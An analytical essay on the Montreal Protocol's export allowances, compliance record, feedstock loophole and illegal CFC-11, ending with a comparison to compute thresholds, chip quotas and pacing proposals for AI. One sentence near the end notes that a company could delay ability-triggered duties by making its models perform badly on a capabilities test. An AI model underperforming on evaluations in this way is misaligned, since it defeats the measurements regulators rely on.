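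TEAP's task force reported in 2004 finding no evidence of a CFC shortage in recent years. Bulk prices in Article 5 countries were not rising, and the parties later said this might be holding back alternatives. But the task force could not reach a firm conclusion about the years ahead because the parties' data were too poor.

According to Brack and colleagues, the task force found that reported world production was well below reported consumption in every year from 1994 to 2002. In 1995 the gap was 27,000 ODP-tonnes, about 10% of consumption. A real gap of that size would have caused shortages and raised prices, but CFC prices fell to their lowest levels in this period. TEAP suspected that countries were overstating consumption or understating production. A country that failed to record its exports would have overstated its consumption. By 2006 the Ozone Secretariat's figures showed production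 slightly above consumption for 2002, so part of that year's gap probably came from data that were later corrected.

A CFC shortage would have done the most harm in medical inhalers. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2004) concluded that the end of CFC inhalers in industrial countries would not significantly affect treatment in Article 5 countries. But local manufacturers needed a steady supply of components while they switched to CFC-free inhalers, and some might have trouble paying for the change.

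In 2005 the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision XVII/12*, which states that Article 5 factories and recycled stocks could supply enough CFCs. It urges industrial countries to ask each importing government for written confirmation that it needs the CFCs and that the purchase would not put it over its limit. It also urges producers to phase out production for developing countries faster.

The request for confirmation did not work well. European companies often got no reply, so their informal practice was to ask twice and then ship anyway. Some producers sold CFCs to other European companies, which exported them, so a government had to track the chemicals through several owners. The United States decided not to seek confirmation. Importing countries had sent it no letters under a similar request from 1993, and by 2005 it exported very little. Its officials thought that lowering the American allowance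 was a better use of their time.

### The American rule of 2005

EPA lowered the allowance in a rule that took effect on 29 December 2005, six years after the Beijing meeting. Until then, American regulations used the old percentages of past production, although the treaty already bound the United States to the Beijing limits. The delay did little harm, because companies were making far less than the regulations allowed.

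For CFCs, EPA went further than the treaty required by basing its baselines on exports from 2000 to 2003 instead of 1995 to 1997, arguing that recent figures better reflected what developing countries needed. The new baselines total about 346 tonnes, or 283 ODP-tonnes, mostly of the solvent CFC-113. The old rule had allowed the United States about 46,700 ODP-tonnes. Companies could make half of the new baseline in 2006 and only 15% from 2007.

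Methyl bromide was a much larger business, and EPA followed the Beijing formula exactly in regulating it. EPA set baselines for three companies from their 1995 to 1998 exports to Article 5 countries, and allowed them 80% of those baselines from 2006 to 2014 and nothing from 2015.

| Company | Baseline (kg) | Yearly allowance, 2006 to 2014 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes Chemical | 3,825,846 | 3,060,677 |
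| Albemarle | 1,152,714 | 922,171 |
| Ameribrom | 176,903 | 141,522 |
| Total | 5,155,463 | 4,124,370 |

The yearly total equals about a sixth of the methyl bromide production that countries reported worldwide for 2004. After the ordinary American phase-out date of January 2005, the companies could make about 37,000 tonnes over nine years. The rule bans US sales of methyl bromide or CFCs made for these exports. EPA received no comments on its proposal.

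EPA defended the methyl bromide allowance by arguing that if American companies stopped exporting, developing countries would build new plants and make the same amount, so just as much gas would reach the atmosphere. This would be true only if supply did not affect price, or price did not affect use. Yet in the same rule, EPA argued that cutting supply to Article 5 countries would raise prices and encourage them to switch to alternatives. Both arguments can be partly true, since a new plant takes years to build while a price rise affects buyers at once. But EPA did not estimate how many plants American exports had prevented.

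### A guarantee or a subsidy?

The case for the allowance rests on the ten extra years that governments promised Article 5 parties in 1987. The extra time would have been of little use to a country with no factory if its suppliers had closed. Nobody knew then how quickly substitutes would arrive, or whether countries such as China and India would join the treaty and sell to their neighbours. Without the allowance, a small island with a few hundred refrigerators to maintain would have had no protection against a shortage.

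But the allowance also let companies in industrial countries keep making and selling a chemical that their own governments had banned at home. No government paid them for this, but the right to sell was valuable because new competitors in industrial countries could not obtain it. The allowance also worked against the treaty's Multilateral Fund, because European factories could keep supplying Article 5 countries at low prices while the Fund was paying those countries to replace CFCs and paying some of their producers to close.

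The guarantee was reasonable in 1987, but the parties made it too large and kept it at that size too long. By 1996, enough trade had taken place to show that importers needed much less than the allowance permitted. Negotiators could have tied the allowance to the importers' schedule much earlier, because the ten-year delay had been in the treaty from the start. With better export records, they could also have used actual sales to Article 5 parties as the baseline before the industrial countries' phase-out.

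It is harder to judge how much the allowance added to CFC emissions. The European producers that exceeded their ordinary limits made about a fifth of the world's CFCs in 2003 and about an eighth in 2004, though part of this production may have been for inhalers and other essential uses. By 2006 the Asia–Pacific region accounted for more than 80% of the world's CFC production and consumption, so Asian factories could probably have replaced much of the European supply if it had ended sooner. Prices would have risen somewhat, and some users would have switched to alternatives earlier.

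## Did the design help the phase-out, and what did it leave uncontrolled?

Industrial countries made about 1,016,000 ODP-tonnes of the original CFCs in 1986. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). By 2024 the reported world figure was slightly below zero because countries destroyed more old CFCs than they made for uses the treaty counts.

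The table uses the Ozone Secretariat's August 2026 report, which has 2024 data for every party except Armenia. The baselines come from different years, so their total is not the production of any single year.

| Chemicals (ODP-tonnes) | Production baselines | Production in 2024 | Consumption in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs | 1,124,769 | −1,009 | −1,006 |
| Halons | 231,128 | −405 | −405 |
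| Other CFCs | 3,345 | −55 | −55 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 390,171 | −1,284 | −820 |
| Methyl chloroform | 69,671 | −37 | −37 |
| HCFCs | 74,175 | 13,281 | 12,844 |
| Methyl bromide | 40,407 | 76 | 70 |
| All ozone-depleting chemicals | 1,933,665 | 10,568 | 10,592 |

Apart from exemptions, the 2024 limit was zero for every group in the table except HCFCs. Nearly all remaining consumption is of HCFCs in Article 5 parties, which consumed 36% of their combined baseline in 2024, against a limit of 65%. The limit fell to 32.5% in 2025, so these parties together had to consume about 10% less than in 2024. Those that had reported 2025 data by August 2026 account for only a quarter of the combined baseline, too little to show whether the whole group made that cut.

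HFC consumption is also below the limits overall. Industrial countries consumed about 47% of their baseline in 2024, when most of them were allowed 60%. Article 5 parties, whose first limit is a freeze, were 20% below their baseline.

### The compliance record

Six Article 5 parties reported consumption above their limits for 2025. Three of the cases involve ozone-depleting chemicals, and their combined excess was only 22 ODP-tonnes.

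| Party | Chemical | Limit (ODP-tonnes) | Consumption (ODP-tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Methyl bromide | 0 | 19.2 |
| Congo | HCFCs | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Equatorial Guinea | HCFCs | 2.05 | 4.63 |

Argentina's case may be dropped. Sri Lanka first reported 34 ODP-tonnes of methyl bromide for 2024, then confirmed that all of it was for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which doesn't count toward the limits. The other three cases, in Mali, Mongolia and Samoa, involve HFCs. Two HFC cases from 2024 also remain unexplained, and in one, Cabo Verde reported nearly three times its limit.

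North Korea's breach lasted longer. The Ozone Secretariat's August 2025 report shows that the country made 24.77 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs in 2023 and 21.61 in 2024, against a limit of 17.9 in both years. It had already promised the parties that it would keep to a lower level.

These are small quantities, but the record depends on what governments report. A secret factory would not appear in it.

### Would countries have cut anyway?

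The treaty did not necessarily cause the fall. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, set out the argument for doubt before testing it. No one can force a country to join a treaty, so each government compares the cost of cutting with its own benefit. If cutting is expensive, many countries will stay out and benefit from others' cuts. If it is cheap, most will join, but most would have cut anyway. On this reasoning, a treaty that nearly every country joins has probably changed little.

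In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found support for this view. They concluded that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country chooses its own best response to what the others do, without cooperating. Sandler and Murdoch also reported, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries' cuts.

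Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that most of the emission figures had been imputed with a formula because measurements were missing. The figures showed larger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP, and the formula itself may have created the link with national income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments had been responding to the information available at the time, which was this dataset. That is a fair defence of the figures as a guide to what governments believed about each other, but a weak one of them as a measure of what governments did, since some of the estimated cuts may never have happened.

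Even with perfect data, the test would cover only the years when the treaty required at most a freeze. It could not show whether countries would have gone on to phase out CFCs.

Swanson and Mason used data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed with income before the limits applied. Production rose until income reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then began to fall. Because most countries were still well below that income, Swanson and Mason projected that production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty.

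The estimate of a tripling is probably too high, because the data end in 1988, the year scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and governments would have responded to that news even without a treaty. But a worldwide phase-out without one would have required poorer countries to give up CFCs at far lower incomes than the earlier pattern suggests.

### Were substitutes already available?

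Some scholars and newspapers have attributed the treaty's success to substitutes that were ready before governments signed it. Dugoua tested this by counting US patents and scientific articles that mention the 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was hazardous air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

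Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the 14 molecules, and the numbers were not growing. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. A second method compared the 14 molecules with a weighted mix of the others, chosen to match their earlier history. It gave smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

Patents rose gradually after the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had already found substitutes and kept them secret, patents should have jumped once the treaty gave companies a reason to file them. Consumer pressure is unlikely to be the main cause of the research, because Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for molecules that had no use in consumer appliances.

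DuPont's history also supports this. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the company stopped looking for further CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and started again in 1986. Many of the eventual substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so few customers would have chosen them without limits or taxes.

Existing alternatives explain many of the first cuts. Companies could recycle CFCs or use them more carefully, and in 1988 American regulators approved HCFC-22 for foam food packaging. Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder. Chemists had known of the most promising molecules for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity and adapt equipment to use them.

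Dugoua's results concern the agreement as a whole, including the later tightening and the national laws that carried it out, so they don't show that this particular schedule was necessary. DuPont resumed its research before any schedule existed, and American companies expected strict rules at home even if the talks failed. Companies' expectation of some binding limit may have mattered more than the exact form of the limit.

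The study also suggests how the new research could fit with the evidence that early cuts were easy. In 1987 governments asked for cuts that companies thought they could achieve with enough research. The limits were binding, so companies did the research, which made the next cuts cheaper. The treaty could therefore have caused much of the later phase-out even if the cuts in its first years looked voluntary.

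### Trade bans, payments and the limits

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives much of the credit to the bans on trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties had their own reason to impose the bans, since production would otherwise have moved to those countries. In Barrett's view, the threat of a ban was enough to make countries join.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studied when countries ratified, using a model in which one country's decision to join can encourage or discourage others. Dugoua cites this work as evidence that the trade measures promoted full participation. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the later amendments sooner. Each additional agreement was associated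 with a 36 to 45% higher chance of ratifying the 1990 amendment in a given year. Governments may have been protecting their trade, but those that sign many trade agreements may simply be quicker to ratify treaties.

There is less evidence on the effect of the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007, or roughly $7,900 for each ODP-tonne in the Article 5 parties' yearly consumption baselines, excluding HCFCs. Barrett argues that the money gave developing countries a reason to join, which fits reports that China and India were waiting to see what help they would get. The Fund's effect on how fast they made cuts is harder to measure, because better substitutes were reaching them in the same years.

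Producers' interests and the schedule reinforced each other. DeSombre explains that American companies supported an international agreement partly because they expected rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. The main CFC producers also developed many of the substitutes. The limits reduced the market for CFCs and, because they also bound the producers' customers, created a market for the substitutes.

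Lundberg and colleagues found that countries were on average below their limits for most of the schedules, even though the study made the limits stricter than the treaty's by replacing each step with a straight decline to the next one. This suggests that the limits did not directly determine how much each country consumed, because most countries would then have been close to them. When countries signed a trade agreement without an ozone clause, their CFC consumption rose by about 980 ODP-tonnes relative to the stricter limit, but the average country still complied. In agreements that had an ozone clause, it more than cancelled the increase.

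The limit in force therefore did not hold down consumption in the average country. Future limits may have done so, because a factory owner has little reason to buy CFC equipment shortly before CFCs become unavailable. The Fund's projects and falling demand could also have held consumption down.

The limits on HCFCs also seem to have pushed users towards their replacements, HFCs. Lundberg and colleagues found that a 1% cut in the HCFC limit was associated with a rise of about 0.2% in HFC emissions. But HFC use was growing in most of the world, and their equation does not separate that trend from the effect of the limits.

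None of these studies compares separate baskets with a single basket, or a freeze with an immediate cut, so they are much stronger evidence for the treaty as a whole than for any one of its details.

### The American tax and allowances

American policy gives a more direct test of the weights. The United States let companies trade their allowances, and in 1990 it also began taxing ozone-depleting chemicals in proportion to their ODPs.

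The EPA figures that Mullins reproduced imply that American companies traded allowances for more than 216,000 tonnes from 1992 to 1995, so they clearly used the freedom to move production between firms. The total is weaker evidence that they used the baskets to replace one chemical with another, because a company can buy an allowance without doing so. Companies kept the terms of the trades confidential, so outsiders had no market price to compare with forecasts.

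According to DeSombre, the tax began at $1.37 a pound multiplied by the chemical's ODP. It was originally due to reach $3.55 by 1995, but Congress raised it further, and the rate that year was $5.35. The 1995 rate works out to about $11.80 a kilogram for CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and about $9.40 for CFC-113 (ODP 0.8).

By the mid-1990s the tax had added about 200% to the price of many of these chemicals, and production limits were far below 1980 levels. Dugoua quotes a 1983 forecast that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000%. The comparison is rough, because scarcity had also raised the price before tax. Still, it fits DeSombre's conclusion that the change cost industry far less than many had predicted.

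When a limit is already in place, a tax reduces use only if it is larger than the value of an allowance. Suppose CFC-12 costs $2 a kilogram to make, and the limit is tight enough that buyers will pay $5. An allowance to make one kilogram is then worth $3. A $2 tax lowers the allowance's value to $1, but the price and quantity of CFC-12 stay the same. A $4 tax raises the price to at least $6, so buyers use less than the limit allows and the allowance becomes worthless.

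Most industrial countries that reported their data were well below the freeze in the early 1990s. If the United States was too, its tax on ozone-depleting chemicals probably did more to reduce their use than the limit then in force. Some writers say the tax contributed more to the phase-out than the regulations did. DeSombre answers that Congress would probably not have adopted the tax without the treaty.

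A uniform tax per ODP-tonne treats all chemicals as one large basket, because a company saves the same tax by avoiding an ODP-tonne of halon as by avoiding an ODP-tonne of CFC. At the full 1995 rate, the tax on halon-1301 (ODP 10) would have been almost $118 a kilogram, but the United States spared halons the full tax. Its unwillingness to apply the weights across groups, even when this took only a multiplication, is a practical argument for the treaty's separate baskets.

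High taxes also made smuggling more attractive. An American car owner could pay $200 to $800 to convert an air conditioner to a new refrigerant, while a garage could refill it with smuggled CFCs for much less.

### Feedstock

The world's net CFC production is below zero only because the treaty subtracts feedstock. Factories made 179,037 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, about a sixth of what industrial countries made in 1986.

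Countries reported making almost 654,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out chemicals in 2023 and almost 596,000 in 2024. The 2024 production went mainly to these uses.

| Chemical (tonnes) | Made | Used as feedstock by the producing country | Exported as feedstock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 179,037 | 178,988 | 3 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 352,946 | 319,093 | 23,843 |
| Methyl chloroform | 46,781 | 46,667 | 0 |
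| Methyl bromide | 12,106 | 2,978 | 61 |
| All phased-out chemicals | 595,970 | 551,401 | 25,294 |

Most of the remaining methyl bromide, 8,935 tonnes, was for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. Feedstock use is much larger, about 2.2 million tonnes in 2024, when HCFCs and other chemicals still being reduced are included.

Even small leaks from such large quantities matter. If 1% of the CFCs and carbon tetrachloride in the third column leaked, almost 5,000 tonnes would enter the atmosphere. In *A method for calculating offsets to ozone depletion and climate impacts*, Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues report rising emissions of several CFCs, including CFC-113a and CFC-115, that factories may lawfully use to make HFCs. Carbon tetrachloride emissions have also been much higher than scientists expected, although no one has linked them to a breach of the treaty.

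This gap exists because the design caps neither feedstock production nor the leaks. The parties were stricter with process agents, which are chemicals that help a reaction without becoming part of the product. Only four parties still report such uses, and a decision by all the parties caps emissions for each of the four.

| Party | Most it may add or consume (tonnes a year) | Most it may emit (tonnes a year) |
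|---|---|---|
| China | 1,103 | 313 |
| European Union | 921 | 15 |
| Israel | 3.5 | 0 |
| United States | 2,300 | 181 |

A similar cap on feedstock emissions would be possible but harder to check, because 20 parties reported feedstock use in 2024 and the quantities are hundreds of times larger.

### Old equipment and unlisted chemicals

The limits also exclude, by design, the banks of chemicals in old equipment and foam, and the treaty does not require anyone to recover them before they leak. The deduction for destroyed chemicals gives countries some reason to recover them, but a country that has stopped making CFCs and has a limit of zero gains little from a further deduction.

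In 2024, 27 parties reported destroying about 18,000 tonnes of controlled chemicals. Producers of phased-out chemicals destroyed 11,751 tonnes, mostly carbon tetrachloride, so much of the total probably came from chemical plants rather than old equipment. The negative CFC figure suggests that countries destroyed only about 1,000 ODP-tonnes of old CFCs that year.

The schedules also do not control unlisted chemicals. Besides dichloromethane, Dreyfus and colleagues name nitrous oxide as an ozone-depleting chemical that countries do not have to phase out. The parties can add chemicals by amendment, as they did with methyl chloroform in 1990, but this can take a long time. They did not add HFCs until 2016, although HFC emissions had been growing rapidly since 1990 as companies used them to replace controlled chemicals. Nitrous oxide would also fit these schedules poorly, because much of it comes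 from farmland and limits on factory production do not cover those emissions.

### Illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen unexpectedly after 2012, although the production limit had been zero in every country since 2010. A year later, a second team traced about 60% of the increase (plus or minus 40 percentage points) to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations detected no significant increase elsewhere, but they do not cover every region.

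TEAP later estimated that factories had made 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes of unreported CFC-11 between 2007 and 2019. Spread evenly, that is about 25,000 to 54,000 tonnes a year, compared with the about 24,700 ODP-tonnes of CFCs that all Article 5 parties together could lawfully consume in 2009, the last year before their phase-out.

Most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which releases it slowly, and this helps explain why scientists noticed so late. TEAP estimated that about 300,000 tonnes were still in foam and other products at the end of 2019. Destroying that much would take about three centuries at the 2024 rate for CFCs.

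The main failure was in enforcement, because factories broke a limit that was already zero. But the design made the breach easier to hide. The treaty relies on governments' own reports, and it allows factories to make unlimited carbon tetrachloride for feedstock. CFC-11 is made from carbon tetrachloride, so an illegal producer could get its raw material from a large legal industry.

Emissions fell substantially during 2018 and 2019, after the first report. This suggests that atmospheric measurements can lead to action even when a breach does not appear in official accounts, though it does not show which inspections or closures reduced emissions.

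The parties have also improved their trade records, which can reveal some illegal shipments but not a factory selling to local foam makers. In 2012 exporting countries named the destination for 72% of their exports by weight, and importing countries named the source for 31% of their imports. By 2024 the shares had risen to 99% and 72%. Reported imports and exports also agree more closely. Imports were 22% higher than exports in 2012 and about 6% lower in 2024.

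Stopping illegal production does not undo the damage. Dreyfus and colleagues propose that countries could offset it by destroying old stocks or giving up lawful production of other chemicals. Offsetting even the low estimate of CFC-11 production would mean giving up about 8.4 million tonnes of HCFC-22, more than six times what the treaty still allows countries to make for controlled uses through 2040, so countries would also have to destroy old CFCs. The parties would have to agree to require this, and they have preferred assistance and warnings to punishment. As of 2022, they had never suspended a country's rights under the treaty.

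## What carries over to rules that weight and cap AI computing power?

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators limited the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals because nobody could measure the leaks from every refrigerator and spray can. Some governments now regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for a similar reason. They can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, but they can count the computing power, or "compute", that a company used to build it or that a country has bought.

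### Operations and chip scores

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents.

US export rules mostly count the capacity of chips, using a score called total processing performance (TPP):

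TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 can perform 989 trillion and scores 15,824. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, but each counts half as much, so the score hardly changes.

TPP measures how fast a chip can work, while a training total counts the operations performed in training. If 10,000 H100s run at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach a total of 10²⁵ in 29 days. A thousand would need almost ten months.

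The EU figure is a threshold that triggers duties when a single model crosses it, not a quota on total compute. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, 9 × 10²⁵ in total, without crossing it. Proposed compute "caps" are often thresholds of this kind too. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above an agreed threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system for preventing training runs above one. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, most would set the threshold lower than existing legislation does, but a lower threshold still doesn't limit a country's total compute.

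### The country quotas of January 2025

The closest match to an ozone limit is a set of chip quotas that the United States issued in January 2025 and never enforced. They were part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, let companies from the United States and 18 close partners buy advanced chips fairly freely. It kept strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country got the same quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) of installed chips for 2025 through 2027 combined.

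A country could fill its quota with different mixes of chips, as it can with chemicals in an ozone basket. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the speed at which each chip exchanges data with its memory, about 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100 and 2.04 for an A100.

| | H100s | A100s | Total (million TPP) | Total memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly H100s | 45,000 | 15,600 | 790 | 183,000 |
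| Mostly A100s | 10,000 | 126,500 | 790 | 292,000 |

Giving up one H100 makes room for about 3.2 A100s. The second mix has the same score as the first but about 60% more memory speed, which often limits how quickly a model can answer its users. The first mix uses fewer than half as many chips, which makes them easier to connect for one large training run. An H200 also has the same score as an H100 and does arithmetic at the same speed, but its memory is 43% faster. A country could have switched from H100s to H200s without using more of its quota.

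The quota covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had high enough performance per unit of area. Weaker chips counted as zero, like a chemical that isn't in the treaty's annexes. The bureau also counted only chips it licensed, and each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty such buyers could have received more than their country's quota in a year. Shipments to factories that build or store computing equipment didn't count either. This resembles the feedstock exemption, although the factories had to keep records of incoming and outgoing chips.

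Companies that passed a security review had separate quotas in each country, which did not count towards the national one.

| Period | Limit per company in each country (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

This schedule announced its dates and quantities in advance, but the quantities rise eightfold. The bureau wanted to keep these companies about a year behind the chip clusters needed for the most advanced models, and it had no plan to phase anything out. By 2027 a single approved company could have had more than six times the national quota.

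Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. American industry and allied governments had protested against it. A rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the framework, including the controls on AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As a result, there is no record of how the quotas would have worked.

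### A quota that grows with American sales

A later rule limits exports of some chips to China and Macau relative to shipments to American customers. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has allowed officials to review applications for these exports case by case. The chip must score below 21,000 on total processing performance (TPP) and have a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second, so the bureau no longer relies on TPP alone. The exporter must also show that the total TPP shipped to China and Macau will be at most 50% of the total shipped to American customers since the same product went on sale.

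For a single product, the score makes no difference, just as in an ozone group that contains only one chemical. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumes that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, 85% of them (1.7 million) in the United States. Half of that is 850,000 chips, whatever their score. Adding AMD's MI325X, a rival chip, brings the CNAS estimate to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The estimate could reach 2.3 million if officials allowed every chip that the rule makes eligible.

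The treaty's CFC baseline for industrial countries stayed at the 1986 level, but the baseline for H200s grows. Every two that Nvidia sells to American customers raise the limit on sales to China by one. CNAS reports that H200 sales had largely levelled off, so Nvidia could not expect the limit to rise much. Officials can also refuse a licence to an exporter that is well within the limit.

### Where compute proposals look for models

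Proposals for compute treaties have often followed nuclear agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws instead on carbon emission permits, but warns against taking the analogy too far because "compute is not harm". The same objection applies to an analogy with the Montreal Protocol.

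The Montreal Protocol has come up in AI safety discussions for its trade measures and for the specific indicators that scientists gave policymakers. The American chip quotas came from national security concerns instead. The bureau did not present the ozone treaty as their model, and any likeness to its weights, baselines and baskets is only an analogy.

### A weight for speed instead of damage

ODPs compare chemicals by the damage they do, while TPP compares chips by their speed, which is easier to check. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment before export, and the laboratory can do this by sampling. But no laboratory can test how much harm a chip will do, because that depends on how it is used. The same chip may serve a translation app one day and help to design a weapon the next, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 destroys about the same amount of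 ozone whoever releases it.

The link between compute and danger also changes over time. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty parties would have to revise their thresholds as better algorithms let developers train the same model with less compute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body with exclusive rights to advanced AI development, acknowledges that a compute threshold may stop working if advanced models become smaller and cheaper to build.

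Suppose algorithms improve so that a given ability takes half as much compute each year. After three years, a country frozen at 100 units of compute could do what would have taken 800 units at the start. To keep the country's abilities constant, regulators would have to lower its limit to 50 units after one year, 25 after two and 12.5 after three.

Changing the weights would not solve this. Better algorithms make every chip more capable by roughly the same factor, so new weights would raise the baseline and the current total by about the same proportion and leave a percentage limit almost unchanged. A new ODP likewise has no effect on the limit for a group with only one chemical. The parties would have to cut the percentage every year to achieve what a freeze on CFCs achieved with one fixed percentage.

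The bureau's 2025 control on AI models used a threshold that could move in the other direction. It required a licence to export the learned parameters of an unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best model that anyone could download. As published models improved, companies could have exported stronger unpublished ones without a licence. This suited an export control because a foreign government gains little by stealing a model weaker than one it can get for free. The ozone treaty's parties responded to supply from outside the treaty with trade bans instead of looser limits.

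### Baselines for something that lasts

The country quotas of 2025 had no baseline. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary, pointed out that each country under a quota got the same allocation. India would have had about 0.5 TPP per person and Luxembourg about 1,200. Basing each quota on past purchases would have avoided that disparity but preserved existing leads.

Using a future year as the baseline would give countries with less computing power time to catch up, but countries would probably have a stronger incentive to inflate the baseline than they did with CFCs. Extra chips would raise the baseline and keep working for years, whereas a country could use each extra tonne of CFCs only once.

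Because chips last, a treaty would also have to decide whether to limit new supply or the installed total. The Montreal Protocol limits only new supply. If each chip works for five years, freezing a country's purchases at 10,000 chips a year would still let its installed total grow to 50,000. The 2025 rule avoided this problem by counting installed chips and subtracting those that failed or left the country. To enforce such a rule, officials need to know where chips are years after the sale, and customs records alone can't show that.

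### Separate limits for training and other uses

The treaty's baskets separate chemicals by what they are. Chip rules can separate chips the same way, but most recent proposals separate compute by what a company does with it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. In November the policy writer Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". A few proposals do give numbers.

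*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training stronger models. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government would adjust both minimums as it measured what the newest models could do.

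Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable. Companies would log their chip-hours, convert different chips into H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios and a breakdown by use. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research. In a summary under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI by one year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and would use the year to establish a more durable policy.

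A cap set as a share of current compute is weaker than one set as a share of a fixed baseline. A company with a million H100-equivalents that cut this research from 64% to 15% of its compute would go from 640,000 chips to 150,000. If its total compute doubled every year, 15% would again equal 640,000 chips after a little over two years. The company would still be doing less of this research than it would have without the cap, but the cap would no longer keep it below its original level. A fixed-baseline limit like the Montreal Protocol's would keep it at or below 150,000 chips until the parties changed the number.

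Any limit by use is also harder to enforce than limits on separate groups of chemicals, because a company can switch a chip from answering customers to training a new model within minutes, while a factory can't turn CFC-12 into halon. The two uses also overlap, because companies train new models on some of the answers that old ones give to customers. Dean and Larsen count this overlap separately, at 2% of all compute in their example. They worry most that companies will use outside compute that isn't in the accounts or label capability research as something else. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

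Auditors would have to start from the companies' own logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that meters built into chips, and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, are not yet reliable enough for audits. The ozone treaty's feedstock exemption also depends on use, but an inspector can at least compare how much carbon tetrachloride enters a plant with how much product comes out.

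Some proposals would replace calendar dates with levels of ability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, asks companies to give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. In the post's example, the strongest public model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 169. Such a trigger follows the danger more closely than a date does, and it would still work if progress were faster than expected. But companies couldn't plan around it the way chemical firms could plan around a 1996 deadline, and a company could delay its obligations by making its models do badly on the test.

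### Transfers and rented chips

When one party to the ozone treaty transfers production rights to another, world ozone loss depends only on how much the two produce together. With computing power, concentration also matters. Ten separate clusters of 10,000 chips have the same total score as one cluster of 100,000, but only the owner of the large cluster can easily use all of that capacity to train one model. If ten countries with equal quotas could sell them to one buyer, the total would stay within the limit, but the largest possible training run would become ten times as big. Tradable permits would therefore also need a limit on how many one buyer could hold.

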